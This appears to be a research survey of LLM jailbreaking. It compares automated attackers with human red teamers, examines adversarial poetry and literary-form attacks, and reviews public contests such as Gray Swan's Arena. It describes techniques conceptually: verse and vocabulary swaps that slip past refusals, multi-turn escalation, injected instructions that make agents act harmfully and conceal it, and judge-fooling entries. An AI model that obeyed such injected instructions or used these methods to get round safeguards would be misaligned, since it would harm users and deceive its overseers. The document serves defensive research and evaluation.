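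The library reached 73 strategies with Gemma 7B, a small model, as the attacker. The much larger Llama 3 70B produced only 56, but it had a slightly higher average success rate across the targets and broke GPT-4 Turbo on 88.5% of requests. The number of named strategies is therefore a poor measure of an attacker's strength. One of the researchers' examples, "Expert Testimony & User Experience Combo", combines an expert's endorsement with reports from satisfied users. Both are ordinary persuasion techniques, and PAIR's instructions already included appeals to authority.

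Even with an empty library, the attacking models may well also have started with human ideas, learned from discussions of jailbreaking in their training text. They still had not found everything that people had. When the researchers added seven strategies from academic papers to the version with Llama 3 70B, its success rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 88.5% to 93.4% in the better of two trials. The library grew from 56 strategies to 70, though that increase may include the seven from the papers.

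*STAR*, by a separate team (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), argues that all three programs suffer from "strategy collapse", meaning that each settles on a few well-known patterns, such as role-play, because it keeps using whatever already scores well. People also settle on a few patterns. In the red-teaming challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* analyses, 51% of the dialogues used impersonation or fiction.

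Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models*, made an automated attacker more varied by telling it to make each new prompt as different as possible from the ones before. It succeeded on 87% of requests against GPT-4o mini, compared with 30% for PAIR under the same time limit. But their instructions also suggested fiction and disguised wording, so much of the variety fell within known families.

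*STAR* takes a more mathematical approach. It represents each of a set of known strategies as a vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity towards that strategy. It then finds the main directions c₁, c₂, … in which these vectors differ and creates a new one by the formula

v = μ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

where μ is the average of the known vectors and the weights w are random. A model under the influence of v then writes a description of a strategy. The results are more diverse than those of earlier programs, but every v is a mixture of strategies that the program started with. The model might still write something unexpected in response, though the method gives it no particular push beyond what is known.

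Even if an automated attacker did invent a new tactic, researchers could miss it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compares an attacker that trained alone with one that trained against a defender that was also learning. The first came to use mostly one tactic, while the second spread its attacks more evenly across tactics. The researchers sorted about 250 attacks from each into 35 tactics that the WildTeaming researchers had earlier identified by hand, so a tactic outside those 35 would have been hard to notice.

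### What the record leaves out

Phone jailbreaking began fairly clearly with the first iPhone in 2007, but *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) points out that AI jailbreaking has no well-documented first event. The surviving record of early AI jailbreaks depends on who wrote them down.

Academics date their work, name techniques and cite one another, so they easily get credit for ideas that others had first. *ASTRA* lists only papers from 2024 and 2025 for attacks that are spread over several turns of conversation. But people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed in December 2022 and January 2023 had already described one such technique, asking for a little more each time. Interviewees also described using persuasion, about a year before a 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues catalogued 40 persuasion techniques.

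Hobbyists kept less careful records. Inie and colleagues describe the documentation of early attacks as scattered around the web, except for collections kept by a few very active users, which model developers consulted. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally started on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average. Anyone who watched only those websites would have dated most jailbreaks too late and might have credited the wrong people. The academic dates in the table are also more likely to be too late than too early, because earlier forum posts may have been lost.

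Companies and their contractors have reason to keep their discoveries private, because publishing a working attack helps other attackers. Preamble's discovery stayed private for more than four months. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that earlier research relied mainly on attacks from academic papers, whereas it drew mostly on experienced red teamers working against safeguards in real use. A count of published papers will therefore underrate some of the people with the most practice.

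These gaps probably don't explain why machines were first to find only one of the twelve families. Researchers build automated attackers to publish the results, and a program that found a new class would make a better paper than one that found old classes faster, so the record should, if anything, overstate what machines have found in public. However, companies can run such programs in private, and machine-found strings are hard to interpret. Nurlanov and colleagues say it is still unclear why some swaps carry over to other models better than others. Researchers could record a string as another nonsense suffix even if it exploits a weakness that nobody has identified.

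## Harmful requests written as poems

On the day ChatGPT came out in 2022, users asked it to put forbidden material into poems. Three years later, researchers in Rome wrote the requests themselves as poems. They sent 20 of these poems to 25 models and got unsafe answers 62% of the time (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*).

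The experiment tests an idea about literature more than literary skill, because the people who wrote the poems had no special gift for poetry. They belong to Icaro Lab, which WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025) describes as a collaboration between Sapienza University and DexAI, a think tank. The lab includes engineers, computer scientists, linguists and philosophers, but no poets, according to DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025). Piercosma Bisconti, who wrote the poems with five colleagues, called the group "bad poets" in eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*.

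Federico Pierucci, a co-author with a background in philosophy, told DW that the group got the idea from automated attacks, in which programs like GCG produce nonsense suffixes. These suffixes seem to surprise a model much as experimental poetry surprises a reader, so the researchers wondered whether a real poem would have the same effect.

### How the researchers tested the poems

The poems were in English and Italian. Each described a scene in a few lines of verse and ended with an explicit instruction. The requests concerned cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of human control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Every model received every poem once, with no follow-up, for a total of 500 replies.

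Three open-weight models, which were also among the 25 under test, judged by majority vote whether each reply was safe. People settled doubtful cases, and five annotators rated a sample of 600 replies and largely agreed with the models. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave instructions or useful technical detail, or simply went along with the request, so the success rate doesn't show how often a criminal would have learned anything.

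To check whether the effect depended on hand-written poems, the researchers took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a standard safety test made by the engineering consortium MLCommons. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrote each prompt as verse in a single pass, with five of the hand-written poems as style examples. They then sent both versions of each prompt to all 25 models. The table gives the share of replies judged unsafe for some of the models.

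| Model | Standard prompts in prose | Same prompts in machine-written verse | Hand-written poems (different requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 67% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9% | 77% | 95% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3% | 55% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2% | 5% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1% | 1% | 0% |
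| All 25 models | 8% | 43% | 62% |

The comparison between prose and machine-written verse is the stronger half of the study, because the underlying requests are the same. Verse raised the success rate about fivefold on average. Only Qwen3-Max showed an increase as large as the "up to 18 times" quoted in the abstract. The word "universal" also overstates the result, since Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose and GPT-5 nano refused all 20 hand-written poems.

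### Whether people wrote better attacks than the machine

The hand-written poems had a success rate 19 percentage points higher than the machine-written ones. Pierucci took this as a sign that people are still better at writing poetry, but the experiment can't establish that.

Chance is not the main problem, despite the small number of poems. The success rates of individual poems ranged from 24% to 84%, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. The standard error of the average over 20 poems is therefore

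17 / √20 ≈ 4 points

and a gap of 19 points is unlikely to be luck if the 20 poems are a fair sample of what the researchers could write. They may not be. The paper calls the poems "curated" and in one place the "Top 20", which suggests that the researchers picked them from a larger number. If they kept the ones that worked best, 62% overstates how well their typical poem would do. DeepSeek-R1 had one try at each prompt, and the researchers discarded fewer than 1% of its poems, only for straying from the original subject.

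The requests also differed. Six of the hand-written poems were about cyberattacks and succeeded 78% of the time on average, compared with 44% for the three about manipulation. The standard prompts cover many other subjects, such as hate speech, defamation and sexual content. The two sets can be compared more closely on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the hand-written poems averaged 53% and the machine's verse 45%. That difference is less than half the overall gap, though it comes from only seven poems. The researchers reported no results for their own 20 requests in plain prose, so readers can't tell how much the verse raised the success rate.

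The difference between hand-written and machine-written poems is harder to dismiss for some of the better-defended models. Claude Opus 4.1 gave unsafe answers to 35% of the hand-written poems but only 5% of the machine-written ones. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 50% and 9%. A careful human poem may succeed where mass-produced ones fail, which would matter a great deal to a developer whose model already stops most attacks. But Claude's 35% is seven poems, and selection or easier requests could explain the difference here too.

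A proper test would have poets, amateurs and a language model rewrite the same requests, and would count every attempt. eWeek reported that Icaro Lab planned a public challenge to attract experienced poets. Pierucci speculated to DW that better poets might have succeeded every time. But the choice of model clearly mattered a lot too, since the poems succeeded 100% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and never against GPT-5 nano.

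### Why verse gets past safety training

Bisconti and colleagues favour mismatched generalization, the second of the two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed. Pretraining includes a great deal of poetry, but safety training consists mostly of requests in plain prose. Speaking to WIRED, Bisconti's team compared the model's internal representation to a map with alarms in certain regions, and a poem to a route that avoids them. They also admitted that the attack "shouldn't work", because the harmful content remains visible.

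In the GPT-5 family, the smaller the model, the more poems it refused. The researchers hypothesize that the smaller models may have been unable to work out the metaphors. Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read Base64. Another possible explanation is that small models refuse anything unusual.

In a follow-up from the same lab, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, 2026) tried to find which feature of poetry makes the attack work. They used one open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers to 10% of the standard prompts in prose and 47% in verse. For 30 pairs of prompts, they removed poetic devices from the poems and added them to the prose to see when the model's response changed. On average, changing one device altered the outcome in about 16% of cases.

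After researchers added rhyme to 30 prose requests that had been refused, 7 got unsafe answers, but the rhyme itself was not the cause. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced words that often trigger refusals with synonyms. They then tested vocabulary directly. Putting the harmful terms back into the poems and taking them out of the prose changed the outcomes, but substituting moderately neutral words did not.

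The model processed verse differently from prose. The researchers recorded its attention, a measure of which parts of the prompt it draws on as it writes. A simple classifier could use these records to tell verse from prose almost perfectly, but it was much worse at predicting whether an answer would be harmful. Sorokoletova and colleagues concluded that no single poetic device explains the attack's success, and that verse works by combining many irregularities while avoiding the words that safety training has taught the model to refuse. The poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average, so length may play a part.

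If vocabulary accounts for much of the attack's success, verse is partly a new way of disguising a request, which people had done since the first jailbreaks. It clearly yields many instances, but it is doubtful whether it uses a weakness that older classes of attack do not, and unclear whether repairs for those classes stop it. Machine-written verse succeeded only 5% of the time against Anthropic's models and 9% against OpenAI's, so some developers' existing safeguards apparently stopped most of it before anyone had published the attack. Against DeepSeek's models it succeeded 72% of the time. Judged by whether existing repairs stop it, poetry may have been a new class of attack for only some companies.

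### Other literary forms and newer models

The lab treats poetry as one example of a broader class of attacks that use literary and cultural forms. In January 2026, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues tested 40 hand-written science-fiction stories containing harmful material (*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*). They asked each model to analyse the plot using a scheme that the scholar Vladimir Propp devised for Russian folktales. The average success rate across 26 models was 71%, but the paper gives this figure both for all 40 tales and for the ten that worked best, so it is unclear which set it describes.

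Resistance to poems did not carry over to tales. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 10% of the hand-written poems and 43% of the tales, while GPT-5 nano gave them to none of the poems and 38% of the tales. The tales combine unusual style with fiction and an analytical task that competes with the model's training to refuse. Bisconti and colleagues describe them as a composite rather than an entirely separate kind of failure, so they are closer to a stacked attack than to a new class.

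In the lab's next study, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) automated the writing by having a language model rewrite AILuminate prompts in five forms, including folktale analysis, bureaucratic jargon, a medieval theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. They tested 31 models, many of them newer than those in the poetry study. The original prompts succeeded 4% of the time and the rewritten ones 55%. The theological debates succeeded most often, at 65%, and the memoirs least often, at 37%.

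Success rates varied as widely among newer models as among older ones. The rewritten prompts succeeded 16% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 30% against GPT-5.4 and 73% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five forms did not include poetry, so these figures do not show whether poems still work against the newer models.

These results do suggest that skilled writing is unnecessary. A machine wrote all of these prompts, yet they succeeded more often than the machine-written poems in the earlier study and nearly as often as the hand-written ones. The comparison is rough because the models and requests were different. Still, choosing the right task for the model may help an attacker more than writing good verse.

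### Criticism of the research

The same lab produced all four studies, and outsiders cannot fully check the first because the researchers withheld the poems as too dangerous to publish. Without the poems, nobody else can repeat the hand-written half of the experiment or judge how the researchers chose them. The researchers sent the full dataset to all the companies involved before publication, but only Anthropic had replied when *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows* (Farrant, 2025) came out. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that the researchers should release their data.

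The technology critic David Gerard considers the paper marketing, according to a reader's comment under Schneier's post. Seven of the paper's ten authors list an affiliation with DexAI, which offers services in ethical AI and could gain from news of a weakness that every developer shares. That is a reason to want an independent replication, but it doesn't explain a fivefold difference between prose and verse on 1,200 matched prompts.

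### From one idea to thousands of prompts

Nobody ran an automated search program such as PAIR on the same requests, so the research doesn't show that such a program would have missed poetry. The nearest comparison is with MLCommons' collection of known jailbreak techniques. These raised the rate of unsafe answers by 20 percentage points in MLCommons' tests, and verse raised it by 35 in the poetry study, but MLCommons used a different system to judge answers.

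The work documents a division of labour between people and language models. People thought of using verse, and then folktales and theological debates. Once they had written instructions and a few examples, a language model could write thousands of attacks without anyone needing literary talent. Other attackers can automate the idea just as easily. *JailbreakSkill* (2026), a program for automated red teaming, includes literary rewriting among its strategies.

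## People and automated attackers tested on the same defences

Three studies from 2024 and 2025 compared manual with automated attacks, and their results conflict. In two, people broke defences that automated attacks could not. In the third, people who automated their attacks did better than people who wrote every attempt by hand.

### Professional testers against six programs

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced red teamers at Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, attack four defences built on the same small model, Llama 3 8B. The test used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Two of the defences, RR and Cygnet, disrupt the model's internal activity when it moves towards harmful content. LAT trains the model against attacks on its internal activity, and DERTA trains it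 to break off a harmful answer partway through.

Each tester had 30 minutes per request in a chat window, with no limit on the number of messages. If the first tester got only part of an answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. The researchers also ran six programs, including GCG and PAIR, each of which had to succeed with a single message. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

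| Defence | People | Six programs combined | Best single program | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 52% | 8% | 5% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75% | 10% | 6% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 88% | 68% | 35% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 70% | 0% (its developers' own tests) | 0% | 16.5 minutes |

Most of the testers had worked on at least three leading language models before release. They adapted to each defence. RR made the model produce gibberish when certain words came up, so testers found ways to avoid those words. One tester had relied on a trick against Cygnet, found that it hardly ever worked on LAT, and came up with another. The automated attackers ran with their default settings.

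About 92% of the successful human attacks used more than one message, but the programs were limited to one. Crescendo, an automated attack that also uses several messages, would have been a fairer comparison, but its code was not yet public. The experiment therefore compares multi-message attacks with single-message attacks at least as much as it compares people with programs.

The human attackers also cost far more than the automated ones. Three 30-minute attempts on each of 240 requests could take up to 360 hours per defence. Li and colleagues put the difference at orders of magnitude and said that a comparison at equal cost might come out differently. A peer reviewer, whose comments appear in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), asked how much money the human attacks had cost and how people could serve as a yardstick when their skill varies so much.

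Subject expertise mattered too. In a separate test, the researchers used a model from which they had tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to recover that knowledge in 30 minutes, so the researchers gave them 240 hours in total for 43 questions. The testers still beat the six programs combined by about 26 percentage points.

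### Twelve defences and a prize contest

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues gave the programs a better chance by adapting them to each of 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero for attackers. The researchers used a gradient method, a language model trained by reinforcement learning (which rewards it for successful attacks), an evolutionary search program, and people. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. But the researchers chose whichever attackers seemed most promising for each defence, so at most eight of the 12 were tested against both people and a program.

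The human attackers competed in an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote prompt injections for an AI agent doing office tasks, such as handling Slack messages or travel bookings, and could watch the agent's reasoning as it read them. The search program attacked the same kind of agent, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

The search program broke 69% of the 29 scenarios it shared with the contest. Together, the contestants broke all 29, even though nobody had told them that a defence might be in place. When the program attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after every attempt.

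RR, which Scale AI tested, is a defence from research on what its makers called circuit breakers. Nasr and colleagues also attacked a circuit-breaker defence, using their reinforcement-learning program. The program succeeded on every HarmBench request they tested, whereas Scale AI's human testers had succeeded on 52% and the six older programs on 8%. The newer program had up to 160 tries per request, could use the target model's probabilities, and had the methods section of the defenders' paper to work from. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that people's large lead in 2024 was due in large part to weak programs.

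### Why training on known attacks fails

Several of these defences trained a model to resist known attacks in the hope that it would also resist others, but it mostly didn't. Standard attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, succeeded 2% of the time in its developers' test, while the search program's attacks succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, a similar defence, failed in every case the researchers tried, mostly because the attacking model learned to imitate instructions from the system's operator.

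A collection of attacks is tiny compared with everything an attacker could write. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* that models quickly overfit to the patterns in such a collection, learning to resist those patterns and little else. Attackers also go second, so they can study the finished defence and look for attacks the collection left out.

Researchers on image recognition had the same trouble years earlier. They got meaningful protection only when they searched for new attacks throughout training, against the model as it stood at each step. In symbols, they looked for the parameters θ that solve

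min over θ of the average over x of [ max over a in A of L(θ, x, a) ]

where x is an ordinary input, a is an attack on it, and L is a loss that is high when the attack works. A is the set of attacks that the search can produce. Training on a fixed collection replaces the maximum over A with a few examples chosen in advance. Even the better method protects only against attacks in A, and a new class of attack is likely to lie outside it.

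The retrained filter that Peng and colleagues tested succeeded, but it didn't face attackers who adapted to it, as the defences that failed in the 2025 study did. In the search program's attempts, the researchers in the 2025 study saw different encodings, languages, file formats and fake system messages, but no completely new strategy. A company that has trained its model on a class of attack therefore can't assume that the model will resist new variations of that attack.

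### Computer security or image recognition

Nasr and colleagues use their results to argue that attacking language models is more like computer security, where most attacks come from human ingenuity, than like attacking image recognition. An attacker can change an image in small steps, following the gradient towards success, but text can't be changed so gradually. Changing one word can alter a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably, so gradient methods are slow, compute-intensive and unreliable on text. Success is also harder to define precisely.

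Their own experiments support this only in part. Programs broke most of the defences, and the researchers expected programs with a larger budget to overcome much of the remaining resistance. They also claimed human superiority only for "this moment in time". OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported the opposite result on scenarios from another contest, where a trained attacker succeeded on 84% of them and people on 13%.

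An automated attacker may still need human help to get started. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker did badly until a few of its attempts happened to partly work, and then it improved rapidly. Such a program learns from its successes, so it cannot improve until it has some. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reported that two other attackers of this type, RL-Hammer and PISmith, never found a successful attack on the leading models. One weak but working example from a person might have helped those programs more than many more hours of computing.

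### Where automation did better

The best evidence for automation comes from Crucible, a website run by the security company Dreadnode, where people practise attacking AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. In a typical challenge, the user tries to get a chatbot to reveal a secret it has instructions to protect. Users who worked only by hand eventually solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried, and those who used any automation solved 69.5%.

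Only 347 pairs, about 5% of the total, involved automation. Of these, 160 were fully automated and succeeded 76.9% of the time. The other 187 mixed automated and manual sessions and succeeded 63.1% of the time. The researchers recommend combining human creativity with automation, although the combination did worse here than automation alone. Perhaps some people turned to a script only after getting stuck, which would put more of the hard cases in the mixed group.

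The main comparison is unreliable because users chose their own methods. Someone who can write a script to attack a chatbot probably knows more about security than the average visitor and is more determined to win. Sorting sessions partly by length adds to the problem. The researchers first labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated, then used a trained classifier and language models to sort the less obvious cases. A visitor who gave up after three tries would therefore usually count as a failure of the manual approach. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so persistence could explain much of the difference in results.

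When people did succeed by hand, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. Mulla and colleagues warn against reading much into this difference, because people don't usually write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes.

In this study, a person decided what each automated script would try. One script got a chatbot to reveal the contents of a protected database table on its 614th attempt, after working through variations on a database command. In another example, someone typing by hand got the secret in 12 attempts by disguising the request as a guessing game. The study gives good reason to think that a script helps once somebody has an idea for an attack, but it doesn't show that scripts can generate those ideas.

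A second Dreadnode study, *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 language models working without a person. The models received the same instructions and starting code as Crucible's users, on a wider set of 70 challenges, with about ten runs at each. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43. Its successful runs took minutes, while people's solutions took hours or even months, but the human times are calendar time, so they include any nights and weekends between attempts.

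People solved some challenges that no model did. Two of these were among the hardest, and only 5 of 90 users solved one and 2 of 39 the other. With so few successes, people may have solved these two only because so many of them tried. That explanation is less convincing for a challenge called extractor2, which 99 of 444 users solved but no model did. All 12 models are now well out of date, so this is weak evidence about what today's best models can do.

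### What pooling does to the figures

The perfect score in the 2025 contest is for all participants counted as a single attacker. A large group can score almost perfectly even if each member is a very weak attacker. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. But many contestants know the same tricks, and if the 500 had only as much variety as 50 independent people, the chance would fall to 39%.

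The contest looks much closer when people are scored individually. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. These scores are rough because the three put different amounts of effort into different scenarios.

The program had only one run at each scenario. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and thought that several independent ones would help a great deal. Four runs would be enough to reach 99% if each had a 69% chance of success on every scenario. The real gain would be smaller, because some scenarios were much harder than others and the program would probably keep failing on the same ones. Still, much of the gap between 69% and 100% could come from giving one side more chances. The researchers also compared the two sides by number of queries, apparently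 with a separate allowance for each participant. If so, 400 people with 50 queries each could make 20,000 attempts while the program made 50.

Pooling results helps automated attack programs too. In the Scale AI study, the best single program broke the DERTA defence on 35% of requests, and all six together broke it on 68%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same problem in published comparisons between programs. One paper had given its own method 392 chances per request and GCG only one. With 392 chances, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% probability of succeeding at least once. The researchers also sent plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each. They set the model to vary its answers widely, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in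 an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

The pooled figure still matters to a company about to release a product, since thousands of people will attack it and one success may be enough to cause harm. It is much less useful to a company deciding whether to hire another tester or pay for more computing, because that decision depends on how much each additional tester or run would add.

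### Successes are not classes

None of these studies counted new classes of attack. Contestants in 2025 produced 265 successful attacks on the Spotlighting defence and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, but the researchers did not report how many different weaknesses these used. The prizes may have encouraged repetition. Each challenge offered $200 for the shortest successful attack, and contestants could take the prize from one another by finding a shorter one. The organisers meant this to reward innovation, but contestants could win more easily by shortening a working attack than by looking for a different kind.

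At Scale AI, testers filed each success under one of seven tactics the company had drawn from its client work. The categories were broad ("Obfuscation" and "Request Framing", for example), so testers would probably have filed an attack that used a new weakness under one of them. The 2025 study included a quick check of the search program's attempts for new strategies, but the paper mentions no such check of the contest entries. People may well have found more new classes of attack than the programs did, but these experiments can't show it.

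### What a fair comparison would need

An equal-budget comparison of people and automated attackers would need a common unit, and money is the obvious one. For each defence, researchers would spend the same sum on testers' wages as on computing for the attack program. They would restart the program until its budget ran out, and plot each side's success against its spending. A third group, in which people work with programs, should get the same amount.

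People and automated attackers would need the same requests and the same access to the target, including any ability to hold a conversation with it, see its probabilities or read about the defence. Researchers would have to assign people to methods at random, so that the most skilled didn't all choose automation. They should also report how a typical person did, how the best did, and how success grew with the size of the group. Repeating the plain requests would provide a baseline with almost no effort.

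The same judge should score every answer, without knowing who wrote the attack. The comparison may still mislead if the judge makes different mistakes on different kinds of answer. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attackers break each of two systems half the time, but a judge that scores about 80% of each system's answers correctly could still produce success rates of 60% and 46%.

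To count classes of attack, the researchers could repair the defence using only the attacks that the programs found, then try the human attacks on the repaired version. They would then return to the original defence, repair it using only the human attacks, and try the programs' attacks. Human attacks that still worked after a repair based on thousands of the programs' examples would be good candidates for classes that the programs had missed.

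## Public contests and the people who win them

A public contest lets an AI company recruit many attackers for a few weeks and pay only the ones who succeed. Organisers also count everyone's attempts, which forums don't, so contests are useful for measuring how much of the success comes from a few people, and for learning what those people did before jailbreaking.

### HackAPrompt and DEF CON

HackAPrompt is an online contest that began in 2023 and whose sponsors include OpenAI. Its organisers say they have given away more than $100,000 in prizes. Valen Tagliabue, who won the first round, had a background in psychology.

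In August 2023, visitors to the hacker convention DEF CON in Las Vegas attacked eight chatbots from companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI. More than 2,000 people took part over three days, in 50-minute sessions at 156 laptops, according to Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots*. They chose from 20 challenges, such as getting a model to make false claims about a historical figure (20 points) or to show bias against a group of people (50 points). Austin Carson, one of the organisers, wanted a varied crowd because people from different backgrounds reason and use language differently.

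Ben Bowman reached first place on the leaderboard after using a simple play on words to get a chatbot to reveal a credit card number. He was studying security at university but said he had never touched AI before. Sven Cattell, who founded the group that hosted the contest, later called red teaming "B.S." in a report quoted in Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025).

### Gray Swan's Arena

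The best-documented contests since then have come from Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, and his colleague Zico Kolter are computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University who helped create GCG, the program that produces nonsense suffixes.

The company's first contest opened on 7 September 2024. Dziemian announced in *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* that contestants would try to jailbreak as many models as possible, as quickly as possible, and that winners would get priority for jobs and internships. Fredrikson later recalled that contestants often broke open models from Chinese companies within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though clever contestants could usually break them within about a day.

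Gray Swan then turned the event into a permanent website called the Arena, where AI companies and government institutes sponsor contests.

| Contest | Targets | People | Attempts | Confirmed successes | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First championship, September–October 2024 | 25 models | 631 | 100,000 | – | $40,000 |
| AI agents, March–April 2025 | 22 models | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | $171,800 |
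| Indirect prompt injection (paper published March 2026) | 13 models | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 |
| Indirect prompt injection, October–November 2026 | – | – | – | – | $300,000 |

Other companies run similar events. CrowdStrike, a large security firm, held a $100,000 challenge in September 2026.

### The 2025 contest on AI agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest contest with available results. The British government's AI Security Institute sponsored the contest along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Contestants tried to make agents break their own rules in 44 simulated jobs. For example, one agent was a medical clerk that must not reveal other patients' records, and another was a sales agent that must not overcharge for insulin. The organisers hid the models' names and added new scenarios each week.

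Contestants successfully attacked every model. About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, but the researchers usually report the share of user sessions in which an attack succeeded, and a session can include many attempts. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%.

Some of these successes came from fooling the judge. Programs and language models scored the entries, and contestants could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person. In one scenario, the agent was not allowed to speak French, and a contestant got it to repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. Another contestant, who was supposed to make the sales agent knowingly charge an illegal price for insulin, instead convinced it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, so the price seemed fair. The researchers found such cases by reading a sample and don't say how common they were.

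They then selected 4,700 of the better attacks with a stricter judge and tried them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten, most models broke them in nearly every scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did no better than the rest, although nobody had attacked them during the contest. One template, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 58% of the scenarios tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those tested on Llama 3.3 70B.

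The prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being first to break a model. Someone with a template that works everywhere can collect successes much faster than someone looking for an unfamiliar weakness. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, which advertises the Arena to AI companies, says contestants have an incentive "to find what's novel", but most of these prizes gave them little reason to. At DEF CON in 2025, the company ran a small contest that it said would reward creativity and persistence over speed (Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*).

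### How much a few people contributed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest with a harder task. Contestants planted instructions in emails, web pages and code files. The instructions had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of this in its final reply to the user. Contestants could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers switched off any separate filters, so real attackers would usually have a harder time.

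Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed the contest, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. But contestants saw only random names for the models, so they could hardly have gone easy on Claude deliberately.

The 50 most active people, about one in nine, accounted for roughly 88% of the attempts and also for roughly 88% of the successes. If the same 50 people led on both counts, the averages per person were:

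| Group | Attempts each | Successes each | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 4,780 | 152 | 3.2% |
| Other 414 | 79 | 2.5 | 3.2% |

The leaders therefore seem to have won mainly because they tried about 60 times as often as everyone else, not because each attempt was more likely to work. This comparison could understate their skill if they spent more time on the hardest models. Still, it suggests that a company could get most of what this crowd produced from about 50 persistent people, if it knew in advance who they were.

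Successful attacks kept coming at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, but they weren't necessarily new ideas. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so a contestant could change a few words of a working attack and count it again. For some models, the number of successes rose sharply at about the time somebody found a template that worked widely.

To find such templates, the researchers took a sample of 2,679 successful attacks and grouped those with very similar wording. Five of the groups included successes in at least three scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. They succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Each of the four groups that covered the most scenarios came from a single person, and the fifth came from nine people.

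Grouping attacks by wording naturally picks out one person's habit of reusing a text, so these four groups don't show that four people made all the important discoveries. The groups also contain only 98 attacks, under 4% of the sample. A template that works widely isn't necessarily a new kind of attack. The simulation template, for example, combines a fictional setting with false instructions, both of which people had used since 2022.

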